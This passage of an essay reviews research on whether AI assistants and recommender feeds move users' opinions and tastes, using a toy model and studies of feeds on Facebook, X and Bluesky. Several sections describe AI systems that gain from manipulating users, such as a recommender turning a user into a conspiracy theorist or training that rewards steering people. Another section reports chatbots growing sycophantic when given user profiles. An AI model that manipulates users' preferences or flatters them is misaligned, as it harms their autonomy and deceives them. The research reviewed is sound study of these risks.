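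Longer trials of ordinary use are harder to run. In 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI published a four-week randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. Heavier users reported more emotional dependence on it. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether the chatbot used voice or text, but participants chose how long to talk, so dependence may have caused the heavier use. The eight-week trial of hidden arguments for a universal basic income measured opinions, but its participants saw too few arguments for it to test repetition.

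### Adding up, levelling off or fading

Suppose an assistant moves someone's opinion by 2 points on a 100-point scale in the first weekly session. The effects of repeated sessions could add up, with each session contributing another 2 points. They could level off, with each session contributing half as much as the one before. Or they could fade between sessions, with each session contributing 2 points but half of the total shift disappearing each week.

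| | End of session 1 | Start of session 2 | End of session 2 | Start of session 3 | End of session 3 | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Levelling off | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Fading | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.2 |

Researchers who measured opinions only at the end of each session couldn't tell levelling off from fading, since both give 2, 3 and 3.5 and approach a limit of 4. But with levelling off the person has changed for good, while with fading she is almost back to her old opinion within a month of stopping. Even with fading, her opinion stays close to the limit for as long as she keeps using the assistant.

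The evidence so far fits effects that level off or fade better than effects that accumulate. The students' answers became more alike almost at once and then regained most of their variety, and the face judgements rose towards the AI's own rate. The best evidence against fading is the small study in which people's moral judgements had shifted slightly further at follow-up than just after talking to a chatbot. It is more plausible that reliance on AI builds up over months, because habits take that long to form and complacency persists despite practice. Greater reliance would lead people to accept more suggestions, which could then influence their opinions indirectly because they would think of fewer sentences themselves.

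A trial could settle this by randomly assigning people to one, five or twenty sessions with either a slanted or an unslanted assistant. Some would get the same argument every time and others a new one each time, to test whether variety prevents levelling off. Everyone would then take the same test without an assistant, immediately and a month later. *Habituation*, a critique of how researchers measure habituation, explains that changes during repetition are a poor basis for comparing people whose training differed, which is why the shared test matters. The researchers would also need to ask some people for their opinions at the start of every session and others only at the end of the trial, to see whether the repeated questions affected the answers.

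Such a trial would need roughly 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, which is about what Jakesch and colleagues found after one essay. Liu and colleagues had 61 participants in total.

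## Whether the user moves toward the model or the model toward the user

Suppose a film service wrongly predicts that a woman likes light comedy, and a year later its predictions match what she watches. The service may have adjusted its predictions to her preference for bleak drama, or she may have developed a taste for comedy. The fourth premise, convergence on the model, is true of her only if her taste changed. Often both the predictions and the user's tastes will have changed, so it matters how much of the gap each change closed.

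### A model with two equations

Some simple arithmetic shows what this depends on. The model below is only an illustration and doesn't rest on data. Let x be the woman's taste on a scale from 0 for light comedy to 10 for bleak drama, and let m be the service's estimate of it. Each round of suggestions changes both:

x′ = x + a(m − x)

m′ = m + b(x − m)

The left-hand sides are the new values. In each round, she closes a share a of the gap and the service closes a share b. Suppose x starts at 10, m starts at 0, a is 0.1 and b is 0.3. In the first round, her taste falls from 10 to 9 and the estimate rises from 0 to 3. The gap is now 6, so the second round takes them to 8.4 and 4.8. Every round removes 40% of the remaining gap, so the two values converge.

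To find out where, multiply the first equation by b and the second by a, then add them. The changes cancel, so b·x + a·m stays the same in every round (here it is always 3). Once x and m are equal, this total is a + b times their common value, which gives:

Meeting point = (b·x0 + a·m0) / (a + b)

Here x0 and m0 are the starting values. The meeting point is 3 / 0.4 = 7.5, so the woman has moved a quarter of the way to the service's first guess. If she instead adapts three times as fast as the service learns, they meet at 2.5. Halving both rates would slow the process without changing the meeting point.

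The same formula applies to the fifth premise. If the service starts with the same estimate for everyone, as it might with new customers, each person's final taste is b/(a + b) times the original one, plus the same constant for everyone. Differences between people are multiplied by that factor, and the variance by its square. With a factor of 0.75, the variance falls to about 0.56 of its original value. Three people with tastes of 2, 5 and 8 and a shared first estimate of 5 would end up at 2.75, 5 and 7.25. If the service had started with an accurate estimate of each person, none of their tastes would have changed.

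So far the woman has nothing to hold her in place. She may have a lasting taste that keeps reasserting itself, which a third term can represent:

x′ = x + a(m − x) + c(x0 − x)

This changes the outcome if the service keeps learning, because her taste then eventually returns to x0. The service's estimate, m, stops changing only when it equals her taste, x. At that point a(m − x) is zero, so her taste can stop changing only if c(x0 − x) is also zero, which happens at x0. With c at 0.05, her taste falls to about 8.0 by the fifth round, then recovers to 9.1 after 30 rounds and 9.6 after 50.

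If the service never updates its estimate, she doesn't go back. The two pulls balance at (a·m0 + c·x0) / (a + c), or about 3.3, and she stays there as long as she uses the service.

| | Her final taste, starting at 10 | Variance between people, if all start with the same estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Service learns faster than she adapts | 7.5 | Falls to 56% |
| She adapts faster than the service learns | 2.5 | Falls to 6% |
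| Lasting taste, service keeps learning | 10 | Returns to 100% |
| Lasting taste, service never learns | 3.3 | Falls to 11% |

This suggests that an outdated user model is more of a threat than one that keeps up with the user. ChatGPT's saved note "User likes Nirvana" acts like a fixed estimate if nobody corrects it, while a summary that updates itself is closer to an estimate that keeps adjusting to new evidence.

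It also shows how much depends on c. The students whose answers regained most of their variety after they stopped using ChatGPT behaved as if c were above zero. But if the woman's idea of her original taste slowly shifts along with what she watches, the pull is toward that shifted idea, and some of the change becomes permanent.

### Why accuracy can't show who moved

In the first two rows of the table, the service ends up with a perfect estimate. A company that checked only the estimate's accuracy would miss that the user moved three times as far in the second row as in the first.

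In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) built a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. A 2023 survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, which has the same main title, gives two everyday examples. When a video service predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes a click more likely. A traffic service that predicts an empty road sends drivers there, and they fill it.

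Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways for such a model to do well. It can fit people as they are, which they call learning, or change them so that they are easier to fit, which they call steering. They split a new model's error on the people it has influenced into its error on people as they were before, plus the change in error caused by its influence. If that change is negative, steering has reduced the model's error.

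Companies usually deal with changing users by retraining their models on fresh data. Suppose a viewer would give a film three stars without seeing a prediction, and her rating rises by 0.2 stars for each star the displayed prediction is above three. A prediction of five produces a rating of 3.4. The service retrains and predicts 3.4, which produces 3.08, and after a few more rounds both are very close to three. But if each extra star of prediction added 1.2 stars, a prediction of five would produce 5.4, then 5.88, and on a scale with no upper limit the ratings would keep rising. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if people's behaviour is not too sensitive to changes in the model, compared with how sharply the training penalises errors.

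The basic theory makes the strong assumption that people have no memory. They always respond to the same model in the same way, however long they have used it. The theory can therefore describe a viewer who rates a film too highly because of a number on the screen, but not one whose taste has permanently changed.

Honest forecasting also leaves open whether the user or the model moved. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can shape outcomes and still predict them reliably. If people buy a product with exactly the probability that a company announces, half will buy after a forecast of 50%, and 90% will buy after a forecast of 90%. Both forecasts are accurate, but the company determines how many people buy by choosing which one to announce.

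A model can also come to fit its users better because the users it doesn't suit leave. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, simulated a news service whose users became more loyal if the top story interested them and less loyal if it didn't. After a few hundred rounds, usually only one type of user was left. Someone who surveyed the remaining users of a real service like this might conclude that it had made people alike.

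People sometimes change their behaviour to teach the model. Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* describes an experiment at Washington University in St. Louis with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. People who thought their decisions would train an AI system refused unfair offers more often, at their own expense. They kept doing so later, when no AI was involved. Their behaviour changed because of the model but did not move toward the model's representation of them.

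An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would shift each person's user model slightly in a random direction and, some months later, test the person's tastes outside the service. They would have to include people who had stopped using it. If people's tastes had shifted in the same direction as their models, the models would have changed their tastes.

### Systems that gain from changing people

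In the two-equation model, the service only estimates the woman's taste. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2019 that a system designed to maximise clicks can also raise its score by making its users more predictable, since predictable people are easier to please. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, and changing the user may do that.

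Krueger and colleagues made the same point about accuracy and then tested when a learning program would find this shortcut. In one test, a program had to predict two random numbers that averaged zero, so the best guess for both was zero. But a guess above 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable in the next round, and so easier to predict. With ordinary training, the program kept guessing close to zero and so passed the test.

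Krueger and colleagues then added a second layer of training, which ran many copies of the program side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Programs now often learned to make the bad guess, because a copy that had made its later task easier went on to score better and was more likely to survive. The researchers had not changed the goal, so a company could introduce the same problem through what looked like a routine technical improvement.

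In the simulated news service, this second layer made predictions improve faster, and users' interests also changed faster and further. The effect appeared only among programs that were right more than 60% of the time, while less accurate ones caused less change with the second layer than without it. But the researchers had programmed the simulated users so that seeing a story on a topic always raised their interest in it. The result shows that training can exploit such a weakness, but not how large the weakness is in real readers.

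In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) tried to measure harmful shifts in users' tastes caused by recommenders. They represented simulated users' tastes as points on a circle, with all users starting in roughly the same place. Users chose more predictably in some parts of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement from them there. One recommender optimized long-run engagement, and another optimized only the next choice. A third optimized long-run engagement but was also rewarded for items that suited the users' original tastes and for items that suited the tastes they would have developed with random suggestions.

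| How well the chosen items suited | Long-run recommender | Next-choice recommender | Long-run recommender with extra credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.71 | 5.28 |
| Users' original tastes | −0.08 | 1.99 | 6.21 |
| Tastes they would have had with random suggestions | −1.09 | 2.01 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got the most engagement by moving its users to one part of the circle, where they happily chose things that their earlier selves would not have valued at all. The third recommender's high scores in the last two rows are expected, since it was designed to achieve them. Its engagement is more informative, because it was about 30% lower than the unrestricted version's, a loss that a company would not accept lightly.

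The researchers also wanted companies to be able to check a recommender before releasing it, so they trained another program on records of past choices to predict how tastes would change. This program overestimated the unrestricted recommender's score by users' original tastes, giving 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08, but still ranked that recommender below the restricted one.

All of these figures come from simulated users. The simulated users' tastes drifted toward whatever was convenient, given what they expected to see. The researchers took this rule from economic theory. They acknowledged that they had chosen a setting in which a long-run recommender would change its users, and that nobody had yet measured how much this happens in practice.

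Limiting how far ahead a system plans only partly solves the problem, as *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows. In the paper's main example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob hates the first conspiracy video, so the system loses 100 points, but he loves the later ones, and each adds 100. From the third video on, the system has a higher score than if it had left him alone. A system that looks only one step ahead would never show him the first video, but it would serve clickbait, which raises its score immediately and loses the user's trust later.

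Fixing the goal to what the user wants now gives the system a reason to keep the user from changing. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him believing in them and win him back if he changes his mind. This resembles the service that never updates its estimate, except that here the system actively works to keep the person in place. The 2024 paper compares eight goals, and each either leaves the system with a reason to influence people in unwanted ways or makes it so cautious that it can do very little. One of the safest allows influence only if every version of the person, before and after, would prefer it to having no system, which in Bob's case means doing nothing.

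These arguments make it likely that some systems would benefit from changing their users, but they don't show that the systems have learned how to. A feed may benefit much more from predicting people well than from trying to change them, which is slow and uncertain. Field experiments on real feeds are better evidence of what happens.

### Simulated users with fixed tastes, and with runaway ones

A recommender can also make people seem to have changed when their tastes haven't. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. They measured how alike two users' choices were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. They compared this similarity with what it would be under a recommender that knew exactly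 how much each user would enjoy each item.

When the recommenders trained on users' choices only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike and then returned to the ideal level of similarity. When the recommenders retrained after every round, they learned from choices that their own earlier suggestions had shaped. Similar users' choices then became more alike than the ideal and kept converging, without users enjoying the items more. The users who lost the most enjoyment were generally those who had become most like their nearest neighbour.

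In this case, a would be zero in the two-equation model. The woman's taste stays at 10, but she keeps clicking on what the service puts first, and the service counts those clicks as confirmation of its estimate. If she stopped using it, she would go back to her bleak dramas the same evening.

The size of the effect also depends on an assumption about how strongly an item's position influences choice. In this simulation, an item in tenth place had to look more than six times as appealing as the one in first place before a user would choose it. Chaney and colleagues based this on how people click on ranked lists, and found similar results with other formulas. But when Matz and colleagues' participants had time to browse a catalogue, its order made no detectable difference to the diversity of their picks.

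In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) assumed instead that tastes change. Clicking on an item strengthens the user's interest in it, and ignoring it weakens that interest. Someone who slightly prefers crime dramas clicks on them a bit more often, which makes her like them more and click on them even more. Her interests become extreme rather than settling between her starting point and the service's first guess.

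A perfectly accurate user model makes this worse. In the two-equation model, a service that learns quickly limits how far the woman moves, because its estimate reaches her before she has moved far. But in Jiang and colleagues' model, a service that learns quickly finds the things she will click on sooner, which speeds up her drift. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, a theoretical paper published by Facebook, describes a similar loop, in which a user who sees more and more objectionable videos may end up seeking them out and liking them.

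Better software would therefore address Lanier's fear of cartoonish agents, but people could still become the caricatures Selinger fears. Which fear is better founded depends on whether people drift toward what a system predicts they like or grow fonder of whatever they already choose. No simulation can answer that question, because in each one the researchers chose in advance how people's preferences would change.

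### Predicted ratings and targeted adverts

The simplest way to test the first equation on real people is to alter the prediction they see and check whether they follow it. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Dan Cosley and colleagues asked people to re-rate films they had already rated. People who saw no prediction gave ratings fairly consistent with their earlier ones, while those who saw the system's predicted rating tended to move toward it, whether or not it was accurate.

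In a laboratory test reported in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013), people rated television programmes straight after watching them, and the predicted ratings they were shown pulled their own. Poor memory therefore can't be the whole explanation for this effect. It could play a part when time has passed, since someone who saw a film three years ago may not remember whether it deserved three stars or four, and could reasonably take the number on the screen as a hint.

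*Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* also reports that the pull was linear over a range of distortions, so a prediction twice as far off moved the rating about twice as far. This matches the first equation, in which a person closes a fixed share of the gap. The pull also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, which suggests that they treated the prediction as information and were not just copying a number.

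But a viewer who gives a programme four stars instead of three may have enjoyed it more, or may only have changed her idea of what four stars means. The Carlson School, the business school of the University of Minnesota, describes a follow-up by the same team in which each extra star in the displayed recommendation raised the amount people were willing to pay for a song by 10% to 15%. People are usually more careful with money than with stars, so this suggests that the recommendation changed what they thought the song was worth, though it doesn't show that they would still want the song a month later.

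The pull also makes a system look more accurate than it is. Suppose a viewer would have given a film three stars and the service predicted five, an error of two stars. If seeing the prediction raises her rating to 3.4, the recorded error falls to 1.6 stars, a 20% drop, even if her taste has not changed.

A targeted advert can suggest what kind of person someone is, whereas a star rating concerns a single film. When people know they were shown an advert because of what they did online, they can infer what the advertiser thinks of them. Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016), in *An Audience of One*, call such an advert an "implied social label". The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are, but can they change you too?* compares it to an older finding that people who are openly called charitable after donating are more likely to give again.

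The team ran four studies, one of them with 188 students who first spent ten minutes on the internet. In one experiment, people felt more environmentally conscious after receiving a targeted advert for a "green" product. The changes in self-image also affected what people intended to buy and other behaviour that fitted the label. "In a sense, you become more like what the ads say you are," one of the researchers told Ohio State University. Ordinary adverts did not have this effect, and neither did adverts aimed at people's age group or other demographics. The effect therefore seems to come from people's belief that a system had drawn a conclusion from their behaviour, rather than from the advert's contents.

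This is the closest anyone has come to demonstrating the fourth premise directly. It is also good evidence for the last of Lanier's five steps, although he thought people fitted themselves to a program's model unconsciously, whereas the effect here depended on people knowing about the targeting.

However, the effect appeared only when the targeting was at least moderately accurate. An advert aimed at environmentalists doesn't turn a man who has never recycled into one. In the two-equation model, this means a drops to around zero when the gap is too wide to be believable, rather than staying constant, so the woman at 10 would probably dismiss a service that put her at 0. People seem to move a short way toward a flattering or plausible description, which makes Selinger's caricature more likely than Lanier's cartoon.

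ChatGPT's memories are labels in plain words, written by a program that has read hundreds of the user's messages, so they might work better than an advert. But most people probably never read them, and a label can't work this way if the user doesn't notice it. It can still change what the chatbot suggests.

### Chatbots that mirror their users

The model's movement toward the user is easier to observe, because researchers can give a chatbot a user's history and compare its answers with and without it. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) did this with 38 American students in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, the students used the researchers' chatbot for whatever they would normally ask one, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave several language models either a student's whole conversation or only a short profile of the student,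 like the ones ChatGPT's memory produces.

In one test, the models gave advice on personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Another language model then judged whether the advice found any fault with the person asking. Giving the models a profile made uncritical answers 45% more common for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable with the full conversations but did not change significantly with profiles. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, did not change significantly with either. Companies have since replaced all five models with stronger ones, which may behave differently.

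Part of this apparent movement toward the user is a general increase in agreeableness. Llama 4 Scout also became 15% more agreeable, and Gemini 9%, when the researchers filled the conversation with artificial exchanges unrelated to the user. A chatbot that agrees more with everybody after a long chat hasn't adapted to the person it is talking to. In the two-equation model, adapting would require m to move toward that person's x.

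The second test comes closer to that. Two models wrote explanations of political topics with and without each student's history, and the students rated how well each explanation reflected their own views. The models also guessed each student's politics, and the students judged the guesses at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases for GPT 4.1 Mini and 45% for Claude Sonnet 4. When the guess was accurate, students rated the explanations about a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale than when the model couldn't infer their politics. When the guess was inaccurate, the history brought no such increase.

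A chatbot can close part of the gap between itself and the user within two weeks, which is faster than any lasting change in people that experiments have shown. If the two-equation model is right, the user will therefore hardly have to move toward it. Jain is more pessimistic. He told Zewe, in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, that people who outsource their thinking to a chatbot may end up in an echo chamber they can't escape.

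His study doesn't test this, because it measured how the models changed and not whether the students did. But the worry is reasonable if people respond as Jiang and colleagues assume. Suppose a student is slightly in favour of rent control, and her chatbot explains housing policy from that point of view. She may keep that view, or she may pick up a new argument each time and become strongly in favour. In the second case, the chatbot would shift as she did, and its user model would be accurate at every step.

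## What experiments on algorithmic feeds show about opinions

Social media feeds have adapted to their users for years, while chatbots have only recently begun to. Twitter introduced its ranking algorithm in 2016, and Facebook's is older. If software that learns what people like can also change what they think, feeds have had more time to do it than chatbots. Researchers have also run much larger experiments on feeds than on chatbots.

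### Moving apart, growing alike or staying put

Internet activist Eli Pariser made the best-known prediction about personalised services in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, warning that they would show people more and more of what they already agreed with. Krueger and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop. If the loop changes opinions, each person's views should narrow and groups that already disagree should move further apart.

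The homogenisation claim predicts the reverse, that the differences between people should shrink.

A third theory, reinforcing spirals, comes from the communication researcher Michael Slater. People choose media that fit their views, and those media then influence their views and what they choose next. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) stress in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that this process need not escalate, because other experiences can weaken it as well as strengthen it. For example, a conservative who reads conservative pages every day may stay as conservative as she was, because her colleagues and family also influence her views.

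Suppose liberals average 30 and conservatives 70 on a question scored from 0 to 100. The filter bubble theory predicts averages of about 25 and 75 after some years of using feeds, while the homogenisation claim predicts about 40 and 60. The theory of reinforcing spirals is hard to refute because it is compatible with 28 and 72 or with no change. A feed could also cause a mean shift, moving the groups to 35 and 75 and leaving them as far apart as before.

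Many experiments measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. People usually rate their warmth towards each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. A Democrat can come to like Republicans more without changing her mind about any policy, so a change in this gap isn't necessarily a change in opinions.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

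*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a three-month experiment run with Meta during the 2020 US election. The researchers replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. About 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram took part.

The change made a large difference to what people saw. On both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less content that was uncivil, and more from moderate friends and sources with politically mixed audiences. They spent less time on Facebook too. *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* reports a drop of 21%, while its author had guessed 8%. Yet the researchers found no significant change in affective polarization, political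 knowledge or polarization on issues.

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that the Facebook feed used as the comparison was not in its normal state. During the experiment, Meta made 63 emergency changes to the feed to limit false claims of voter fraud, and Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election.

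Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the chronological feed's share is set at 100, the algorithmic feed's was 59.1. Reversing a 24% fall would raise that to about 78, so Facebook's usual algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but only about 22% less. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the fall only partly coincided with the experiment.

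The dispute is mainly about what people saw, but it also weakens the null result on opinions. The experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's algorithm, so its results are weaker evidence about the ordinary version.

A second experiment with Meta tested the filter bubble theory more directly. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut by about a third the content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. The users saw more from the other side, but the change had no measurable effect on eight political attitudes, including how extreme their views were. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, notes that this contradicts the prediction that polarized or extremist attitudes would decrease. The Niskanen Center podcast *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*,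 with Andy Guess, concludes that some conservative Facebook users are in a bubble, but that the algorithm may not be causing polarization.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Both of those experiments took something away from people who had used Facebook's algorithm for years. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested the effect of switching an algorithm on. In the summer of 2023, when X let its users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Around three-quarters had been using the algorithm beforehand, so some people had to switch it on, some had to switch it off, and the rest kept the feed they already had.

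The table shows how each switch changed people's answers and behaviour, in percentage points, compared with people who didn't have to switch.

| | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
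| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. Switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the policy and current-events questions. This is a little over half the shift that Jakesch and colleagues found after a single essay, but it came from ordinary use of a real product. Neither switch changed affective polarization or which party people supported.

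The explanation is probably a change in whom people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, X's algorithm showed more posts by political activists (27% of posts versus 22%) and far fewer by news organisations (11% versus 27%). It also showed somewhat more conservative content. People who switched it on began to follow conservative activists, and their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who later turned the algorithm off would still see posts from the accounts they had started following.

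If this is right, a feed's suggestions can have lasting effects without users internalising them. A user may not have changed her mind about Ukraine when she followed a suggested account, but the account keeps showing her arguments, and she would probably regard following it as her own choice.

However, Gauthier and colleagues compared two groups to infer that the effect persists. No one in the experiment switched the algorithm on and later off again. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated than the others, and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but the groups may have differed in ways that nobody measured, such as how much they like to be in control. The algorithm may therefore never have had much effect on the people who were already using it.

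The explanation also fits the Meta experiment by Guess and colleagues better than the one by Nyhan and colleagues. The first left people's friends and pages in place, so old influences could have continued through the chronological feed. The second reduced how many posts people saw from their friends and pages, but still found no effect on opinions.

The shift on X was a change in the average, so it doesn't show whether people became more alike. The results hint that they didn't, because Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, while Democrats' views barely changed. If Republicans moved to the right and Democrats stayed where they were, the parties' supporters ended up further apart. The sample was too small to test this reliably, and X has changed its algorithm since.

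### Making feeds more or less hostile

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Naijia Liu and colleagues tried to create filter bubbles on a site they built to look like YouTube and filled with real YouTube videos. They gave some people slanted recommendations and others balanced ones. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, the slanted recommendations had little consistent effect on opinions about policy. Because the exposure was short, the result is stronger evidence against sudden changes of opinion than against gradual ones.

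Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues suggest in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) that feeds polarize people by showing them polarizing content, whichever side it comes from. Whether readers agree with the posts may therefore matter less than how hostile the posts are, so a feed full of angry posts might do more harm than one full of friendly posts that the reader agrees with.

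In one experiment, researchers recruited 1,256 X users to install a browser extension that reordered their feeds for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and the extension moved them up or down the feed. This changed people's feelings about the other party by about two points on a 100-point feeling thermometer. The change was small, but the experiment was short and only rearranged the posts.

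Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and much longer version. Their extension changed people's Facebook, Reddit and X feeds at the same time for up to six months, and they analyzed data from 9,386 people. Some people kept their normal feeds, and the others received one of five alternatives. These either moved constructive posts up, moved constructive posts up and toxic ones down, replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes or would appeal to both parties, or added news from 95 outlets.

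Taken together, the five alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and shrank the gap on the thermometers by 1.5 points. This gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so Stray and colleagues equate the change with reversing two and a half years of growth. The result might be due to chance, because it barely passed the usual threshold for statistical significance and the researchers had registered ten outcomes in advance. But the estimated effects of all five alternatives were in the same direction, and the combined effect is close in size to what Piccardi and colleagues found.

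People felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. If supporters of both parties reacted this way, their feelings became slightly more alike, because Democrats thought a little less of the Democratic Party and Republicans thought a little more of it. But four of the five alternatives were intended to have this effect, so it isn't evidence that commercial feeds make people alike. The researchers took their last survey while the extension was still running, so it's unclear whether the change would last once people stopped using it.

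In 2021, Ro'ee Levy published an experiment that randomly offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. News from the other side made people slightly less hostile to the other party, but Levy found no evidence that it changed their political opinions. He also found that Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show people posts from outlets they disagreed with, even after they had subscribed. This supports the filter bubble theory's claim that feeds narrow what people see, but not its claim that their opinions change as a result.

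Feeds may have a larger effect on what people believe about each other. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,000 users of Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders build feeds, received one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed them chronologically, and one reduced the influence of extreme and very frequent posters. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026).

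People with the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. But their own posts, likes and shares didn't change significantly. Such a feed could therefore lead someone to conclude that the country is becoming more divided while the opinions of the people around her stay much the same.

### How much the null results rule out

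The Meta experiments were precise enough to rule out effects on affective polarization larger than about 0.03 standard deviations. Polarization in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations over the four decades to 2020, or slightly less than 0.03 a year, so a feed could have caused a typical year's increase without the researchers detecting it.

Most experiments are far less precise. A simple comparison needs about 18,000 people in each group to detect a shift of 0.03 standard deviations, and about 400 to detect a shift of 0.2. Measuring everyone's opinions beforehand can reduce these numbers considerably. A referee who reviewed Brady's plans objected that the experiment would not be precise enough. The original design, with 1,600 people, could detect effects as small as 0.10 standard deviations, but Levy had found effects of only 0.03 to 0.06 with 17,635 people.

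The experiments were also short compared with the years people spend on these platforms, and they changed only part of each person's surroundings. Someone with a chronological Facebook feed still watched television and talked to friends whose feeds hadn't changed. Even Stray and colleagues couldn't alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. If a platform changed its algorithm for everybody, politicians and journalists might write different posts to suit it, an effect that no experiment on a few thousand users can measure.

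All of this suggests the effect on a whole society could be several times larger than the experiments found. But other evidence makes it unlikely that feeds are the main cause of polarization. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that between 1996 and 2012, polarization in the United States grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet. They also found that many other countries saw no comparable rise, although their citizens were online too.

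If long-term users keep following the accounts that an algorithm once led them to, leaving the platform should have more effect than switching the algorithm off. In 2018, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to stay off Facebook for four weeks, and an index of political polarization fell by 0.16 standard deviations. Gauthier and colleagues cite this result in support of their explanation. However, much of the fall came from a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Without that question, the effect was about half as large and no longer statistically significant. People who left Facebook could easily have seen less of this news without changing their views.

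Averages are a particular problem when testing for homogenisation, because they can stay the same while people change in opposite directions. Li and colleagues make a similar point about well-being, citing research in which social media use was associated with feeling better for some teenagers and worse for others. A measure of issue polarization would probably detect the two parties' supporters moving apart or closer together, but it could miss Democrats becoming more like one another, a kind of homogenisation that many people worry about.

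### What people watch, buy and listen to

Researchers can measure variety more easily in what people consume than in what they think. In *Exploring the Filter Bubble* (2014), Tien Nguyen and colleagues studied long-term users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by the University of Minnesota. They compared the tags users had given each film to measure how different the films were from one another. The recommendations became slightly narrower over time, which is the result Krueger and colleagues mention. But the range of films people watched narrowed less among those who took the recommendations than among those who didn't.

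The people who took recommendations may have been more adventurous to begin with, so this doesn't prove that the site broadened their tastes. It does show that people's choices can narrow with little influence from a recommender. If researchers had followed only the users who took recommendations, they would have seen those users' choices narrow and might have attributed the change to the software.

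In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Ashton Anderson and colleagues (2020) represented songs as embeddings and measured how spread out each person's listening was. Listening that came from recommendations was less varied than listening people chose themselves. People whose listening became more varied over time also came to rely less on recommendations. These are only correlations, and changing tastes could explain them, since someone who becomes interested in Bulgarian choirs may have to search for them herself. But Holtz and colleagues' podcast experiment, also on Spotify, found that personalised suggestions reduced the variety of each person's listening, which makes a causal effect more plausible.

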